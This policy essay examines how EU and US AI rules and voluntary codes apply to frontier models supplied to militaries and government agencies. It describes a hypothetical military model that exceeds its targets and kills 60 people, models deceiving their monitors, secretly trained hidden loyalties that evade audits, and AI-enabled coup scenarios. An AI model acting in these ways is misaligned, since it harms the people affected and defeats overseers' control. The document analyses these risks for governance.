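An AI system is a complete product, such as a chatbot or a program for analysing satellite images. A general-purpose model is a component that developers can build into many different systems. The act regulates the two separately. The rules for systems depend largely on their purpose and are stricter for uses such as recruitment, while the rules for models depend on how general they are and the risks of their capabilities. All providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties, with some relief for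 open models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine those providers.

A developer that sells a model to both the public and an army still has duties under the EU AI Act, because those duties arise when it places the model on the EU market. Under Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory introduction, the act likewise covers a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, but not the army's own use of it. The act also covers police use, so police who borrow a military system from an army must make sure it complies.

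A version that the developer fine-tunes for the army is probably covered as well. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle. An army that does the fine-tuning itself would normally become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. It could then claim the protection for national security.

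It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's duties for model providers apply when a developer supplies a model only to a European defence ministry. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", and recital 24 does not mention models. Recital 97 adds that the rules for models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. Read literally, the act therefore still imposes those duties on the developer. But its protection of member states' competence over national security is not limited to systems, and it would be odd to exempt a military program but regulate its main component. The Commission seems unlikely to enforce the literal reading in a case involving a member state's defence ministry, though the text could support it.

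The EU AI Act does not apply to a model that a US company supplies only to a US agency in the United States. The act covers foreign providers when they place a model on the EU market, and supplying a US agency domestically does not do that.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives providers one way to show that they meet the act's duties. The code is voluntary. At its launch, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in full, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The safety and security chapter requires providers to have a safety framework and to report on each model with systemic risk. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

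The code adds no exclusion for government customers, so it covers a dual-use model to the extent that the act does. A signatory must give its model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and may withhold only what national-security laws require it to withhold. A confidentiality clause negotiated with an agency would not by itself justify withholding information. The code is stricter here than SB 53, under which a federal contract can override the duty.

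### Washington's accord and the bills in Congress

No federal statute yet requires developers to publish and follow a framework. The nearest substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: the companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee oversees them all.

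The controls are meant to operate during training and deployment, and neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports an exception for government customers. The general wording therefore covers classified deployments, although an auditor without clearances could not examine them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a court could not enforce it, and Basu notes that it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. On 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

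Three proposals were pending in Congress on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June. None would override stronger state laws. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties.

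These features leave it unclear whether a government-only model would be covered. Under the MONITOR Act, coverage would depend largely on whether "release" includes private delivery to an agency. If it meant only public release, the bill would have the same gap as Anthropic's current policy. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter more for a military model because it concerns harm to outsiders, but an injured person might never learn which model was involved.

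### A serious incident with a government-only model

Suppose a California developer with some staff in New York makes a frontier model for one US military cyber unit. The model runs on a classified network, and no one else can use it. The unit lawfully orders the model to disable an enemy's radar. A nearby city loses power, and 60 people die.

In one version, officers supervised the attack and chose the power station as a target, and the model followed their orders. SB 53 would then require no report, because the deaths resulted from lawful federal activity. Even without that exclusion, a supervised cyberattack would not have met the definition of catastrophic risk.

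In the other version, the model ignored its list of permitted targets and spread into the city's grid. That is probably a critical safety incident, because the category includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This part of the definition does not mention "catastrophic risk", so the exclusion for federal activity does not affect it. The exclusion also does not affect the part covering unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, if death or injury results. But the act does not define loss of control, and the unit might describe the event as a targeting error.

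The developer would have to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report would give the date, a short, plain description of the incident, and the reasons it qualifies. If the model was still spreading and lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority could be a federal body with cleared staff, so the urgent report may be easier to make than the routine one.

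All of this depends on the developer finding out. Neither state law requires the unit to inform the developer, and Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. A model's use of deception to get past its *developer's* controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, but deception to get past monitoring run by the military may not.

| Text | Status | The model followed orders | The model escaped control |
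|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No report | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, unless a federal contract or law prevents it |
| RAISE Act | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 | No report | Developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, if the model has a link to New York |
| EU AI Act | In force | No report | No report, because the model was never on the EU market |
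| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No report | No report, for the same reason |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No known duty to tell an outside body | The company's board committee should hear of it |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Pending | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No duty yet | No duty yet |

The European result would be the same if the city were in Poland, but it could change if the developer also sold the model in the EU. The act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the code, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The developer might object that the act defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, and that this system was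 excluded because it was military. But if the public model had the same tendency to exceed its limits, the developer would have to include the evidence in its assessment of that model.

### Federal supremacy

California's legislature added the exemption for lawful federal activity by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The most likely reason is that the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's operations, so a law that held a developer accountable to the state for a military cyberattack would invite a legal challenge. The exemption also gives the Trump administration, which favours a national law over separate state ones, one less reason to oppose the act.

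The objection is that these laws regulate the developer rather than the government. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld state rules requiring companies that shipped alcohol to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports. A state can therefore impose some paperwork on the military's suppliers. A duty to report that a model had escaped control looks similar, but such a report could reveal a classified programme, which is far more sensitive information than an alcohol shipment.

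A duty that changed the product would be more vulnerable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a contractor from a state-law claim over the design of a military helicopter, on the condition that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications. Courts might similarly block a state penalty for removing a classifier at the Pentagon's request. Federal supremacy is a good reason for a state to yield over the design of a military model, but a weaker reason to give up notice of accidents. SB 53 only partly makes that distinction, because its contract clause can displace either kind of duty.

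### Treaty competence

The EU bases its exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites this article and adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The treaty does not clearly require an exclusion this broad. In its *Privacy International* judgment (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national-security purpose did not by itself take telecoms companies' activities outside EU law when a state required them to hand data to its intelligence agencies. The EU could arguably have used the same distinction here, leaving armies free to use AI while regulating the businesses that supply it. Instead, it excluded military systems regardless of who carries out the activity.

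The appeal to international law is also incomplete. The laws of war restrict whom an army may attack and with what weapons, but they do not require a developer to test whether its model can evade monitoring or to protect the model's weights from theft. A developer would still do some of that work for a model it also sells to the public. For a model made only for a ministry, whether the work is done could depend on national rules and the contract.

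### Secrecy

Publishing a model's supported languages and intended uses could reveal which country an agency is spying on, and an incident report could expose an operation. Legislators therefore have good reason to protect this information, and a state emergency office is poorly suited to hold it.

But secrecy is a reason to limit who sees a report, and the existing laws already contain ways to do that. Developers can redact published documents, and incident reports stay out of public records. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. Under such a standard, developers could report classified incidents to cleared federal officials. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state a copy of each report, which would be a problem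 if the original were classified.

That works only if a suitable federal standard exists and the state can read it. The voluntary framework behind the June 2026 executive order would be hard to use because the administration has kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump on 9 September to publish it. They objected to secret rules for reviewing frontier models. Such rules can be published even when the operations that use the models must stay secret.

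## Arguments for one standard and for a separate government standard

Some people think a state should get a powerful AI model only with the protections any other customer's model would need. Others think an elected government should decide for itself, through law and its contracts with developers. Under a compromise, an agency's safeguards could differ from the public ones if they give equal assurance and someone independent can check them.

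### One standard for every customer

One argument for a single standard is that some dangers do not depend on the customer's motives. Spies can steal model weights from an army, an authorised analyst can go rogue, and a misaligned model can act on its own in a ministry as well as in a bank. OpenAI takes roughly this view of technical safeguards. When announcing its Pentagon agreement, it wrote that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve its models' performance on national-security work. It criticised other labs for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

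Guarded buildings, security clearances and prison sentences for leaks can replace some of a developer's controls against thieves and rogue staff, which supports a separate government standard for those risks. The argument doesn't extend to misalignment, because these measures provide no evidence about how a model will behave.

Commercial protections may also be too weak for an intelligence agency. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy now includes security against theft by states only as an industry-wide recommendation. A single standard therefore makes more sense as a minimum than as a fixed level for everyone.

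The other main premise is that government use of AI can concentrate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed case for this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader, or the head of an AI project could hide a similar loyalty in systems that the military later installs. A few senior people in a company or government could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

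*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues can answer part of this. A court ruling against a president works because officials and soldiers carry it out, and in the coup scenario AI replaces most of them. Their argument is weaker as a description of the present, because no armed force is known to have automated that much of its work.

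Even if both premises are right, applying the same capability thresholds might not prevent abuse of power, because those thresholds mostly concern weapons, hacking and automated research. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that fit the danger better: rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Wider sharing, however, makes dangerous capabilities harder to monitor because more people have them.

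A practical difficulty is that an agency can get models elsewhere. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have options even if every big technology company refused to supply it. This objection is serious for tasks an open model can do, such as sorting intercepted messages, but less serious for dangerous abilities that only a few companies' models have.

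### A separate standard set by law and contract

Pentagon officials argue that the government already has the authority to decide how it uses AI and the institutions to supervise those decisions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said it was "not democratic" for a company to add policies beyond what Congress had passed. He still wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reports that he offered to acknowledge existing surveillance laws and autonomous-weapons policies in writing, and invited Anthropic to join the military's AI ethics board. Michael said the military would be responsible if it used the technology unlawfully.

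OpenAI agrees with much of this. In its national-security principles, it writes that it is neither elected nor an oversight body, and that hard choices about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is frightened that AI companies might behave as if they outranked the government.

Critics doubt that the oversight is good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not "caught up" with some uses of AI and that developers see the technology first, according to Pirate Wires. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials are gaining power to waive requirements while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the workforce that buys and supervises the technology. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman,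 2026) notes that the strategy treats the risks of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

One reply is that weak laws should be strengthened. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, supports both of Anthropic's limits but does not think a company should set them. A new chief executive or board could quietly drop them, and shareholders might dislike their cost. Private limits may also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. As an example of such action, Gantt cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI.

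The example supports Gantt's point about durable protection, but it also shows the harm of waiting for Congress, which could respond only after the spying had happened. A company's refusal might protect some people in the meantime, and voters could still learn about the problem, as the publicity around Anthropic's dispute showed.

Supporters of a separate standard add that a company lacks both a public mandate and the secret information it would need to judge an operation. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, said these decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", Fortune (2026) reported. Even a ban on targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and Luckey does not want a supplier to have a say in that. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives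 Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that democracy entitles elected leaders to make national-security decisions but does not oblige every private supplier to help on the government's terms. Contractual limits could also restrain a future, less scrupulous defence secretary. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use of AI tools as to say the military should use them however it wants. The poll is evidence of what voters want, but it does not give any company a mandate.

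The disagreement between Wiblin and Luckey is narrower than it sounds, because both views allow the government to choose its suppliers. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from someone else, but objects to the government punishing a supplier that says no.

The argument about secret information is strong for decisions such as whether to attack a particular building, but weak for questions such as whether a model tries to evade its monitors, because the model's developer is usually better placed to know that. Altman made a similar distinction when, according to Tillipman, he told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" but that the Pentagon would listen to their technical advice.

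If law and contract are to decide, someone has to write the necessary protections into them. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can do this when they buy a system, by turning legal and policy aims into technical requirements before deployment. A legal review of a new weapon, by comparison, assesses whether using it would be lawful.

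Tillipman is less optimistic about contracts. When the government acts, it is often the only party interpreting what is lawful. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money later. Ending the contract cannot undo a use that has already happened, and the contractor may not be able to end it. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

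OpenAI relies on technical controls to address this problem. It says it runs and updates its own classifiers and can check whether the Pentagon crosses its limits. It also says the contract locks in the current versions of the relevant surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later changes them. Tillipman thinks the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection because they can stop a use before it happens. However, under Hegseth's AI strategy, the department is to use models free from usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' policies. If such rules extend to safeguards against misalignment or catastrophic misuse, contracts could remove the protections they are meant to provide under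 the separate standard.

### Different safeguards with equal assurance

Anthropic's former test for trusted users included half of the compromise, because it allowed different controls if they gave equivalent assurance, but it did not require independent confirmation of the result. OpenAI partly addresses the other half by promising not to deploy powerful AI where no suitable body can oversee its use. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, a Tech Policy Press essay, would leave the Pentagon with final authority over lawful use but accept built-in guardrails as a backstop.

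People who favour a single standard can object that "equal" is easily interpreted too loosely. The developer wants the contract and the agency wants the model, so both have reason to judge the substitute controls good enough. An independent checker would help, but suitable ones are scarce, and even fewer would have the clearances to inspect a classified network. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk reports more broadly. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could help create them by committing to work with them.

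Government evaluators with security clearances, from outside the purchasing agency, could do some of this work. They would still belong to the executive branch, but that matters little for theft and misalignment, since a government does not want its own model stolen or out of control. If the danger is that the president or a minister will abuse the model, a court or a legislative committee with technical staff would be a better choice because it is outside the executive branch.

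Officials could object that an outside check slows the military down and gives another body a veto. Delay is a drawback, especially in a war. But that body could examine the safeguards before deployment and have no say over operations, so no officer would need to ask permission during an attack.

### A biodefence laboratory with the classifiers off

Developers already exempt some trusted customers outside government from classifier blocks. If a developer's classifiers kept blocking a government laboratory that needed help with a dangerous pathogen, a fair single standard would therefore allow the laboratory an exemption on the same terms. That standard would then differ from the compromise only in not requiring an independent check.

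Supporters of a separate standard would cite the laboratory's lawful mission and the government's supervision. The mission is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, but it does not protect against a rogue scientist. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The researcher had died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. Even so, the risk is serious enough to justify replacing the classifiers with a check that would catch one person working alone, such as requiring a second scientist to approve the most sensitive requests.

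### An offensive cyber unit that holds the weights

A military hacking unit wants a model that will write attacks, with weights it can run on its own servers. If a single standard required the model to refuse hacking requests, the unit could not use it for its job. OpenAI rejects a general rule against offensive work, partly because the same operation can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose.

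Commanders are responsible for choosing targets, subject to the law and their political superiors. The developer knows too little to second-guess them and has no mandate to do so. But lawful orders do not make it less likely that someone will steal the model's weights or that the model will carry out unauthorised attacks.

The compromise works best here. The unit would keep control of its missions, while outside experts with security clearances would test whether they could steal the weights and whether the model stayed within its assigned targets. They would need to repeat those tests whenever the unit retrained the model. If the unit refused to admit them, the developer would have a good reason to keep the weights, even though it trusted the unit's commanders.

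### Domestic surveillance with a weak model

Applying the frameworks equally to every customer would not stop a security agency from using a model below every capability threshold to combine phone records, shopping data and social-media posts into profiles of millions of citizens. Amodei warned of this use, in which AI assembles individually harmless data into a full picture of a person's life, according to CBS News. Nor would it stop the interior ministry that reads private messages with a small model.

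The main question is who may set the limit. Michael answers that the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The wording bars "intentional" domestic surveillance, and Tillipman fears it might not cover information about Americans that a broader task produces incidentally. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

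A statute has a decisive advantage because it would bind the agency whichever model it used, including an open-weight one. A company can still refuse to take part while Congress decides. An independent check on the agency would require a court or inspector general with access to its records, since a laboratory that tests for dangerous capabilities would have little to examine. OpenAI has called for authorised reviewers to be able to trace government use of AI, which would help a court or inspector general if the agency kept complete records.

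### A model secretly trained to serve one official

In the last case, a senior official has a trusted team retrain an agency's model to protect the official's interests and hide this from everyone else. None of the three positions permits this. A separate standard relies on lawful authority, and the official has no lawful authority to do this. OpenAI's principles also rule out using its technology to get around lines of responsibility.

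Secret loyalties are hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) follows up on the concern raised by Davidson and colleagues. The researchers gave secret loyalties to models of three sizes, then tried to detect them with black-box audits, which examine a model's responses but not its internal workings. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but detection remained low overall. Checking the training data reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty.

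A government model could therefore pass the same behavioural tests as a public one and still be dangerous. An auditor would need the training data, but the official's own team might control that data if the agency did the retraining. Someone outside the official's chain of command would have to keep the original records. The models tested were artificial and had narrow loyalties, so a loyalty that affected more of a model's behaviour might be easier to notice.

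The Pentagon has its own reason to support such audits. It fears that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into Claude, which is technically the same problem as a disloyal official doing so. An independent check of training data would protect the military in the first case and the public in the second.

### What the disagreements are about

Part of the disagreement comes from treating misuse, misalignment and theft as one danger. Michael's appeal to trust the military is relevant to whether soldiers will obey the law, but a model could disobey even law-abiding soldiers. Likewise, the danger that spies will steal the weights is no reason for a developer to reject a lawful target. Someone can accept the Pentagon's authority over operations and still insist on strong containment and security for every model.

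| Disagreement | Kind | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether vetting staff prevents as much misuse as classifiers do | Fact | Comparable records of attempted and successful misuse |
| Whether an agency can protect model weights from other states | Fact | Attack tests by experts from outside the agency |
| Whether military oversight has enough skilled people | Fact | Staffing figures and the results of past reviews |
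| Whether AI could soon replace the people a coup requires | Fact | Evidence of which military jobs AI can do unaided |
| Whether a supplier may refuse lawful work without punishment | Legitimacy | Legislation and court rulings |
| Who interprets the law during a secret operation | Legitimacy | A statute that gives the task to a particular body |
| Whether trust in an agency makes containment unnecessary | Disappears once misuse and misalignment are separate | No further evidence about the agency's staff is needed |

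The factual disagreements are not easy to settle either, because an agency may hold the misuse records, attack test results and staffing figures, and may have good reasons to keep them secret. The public then has to decide whose account to accept, which is again a question of legitimacy.
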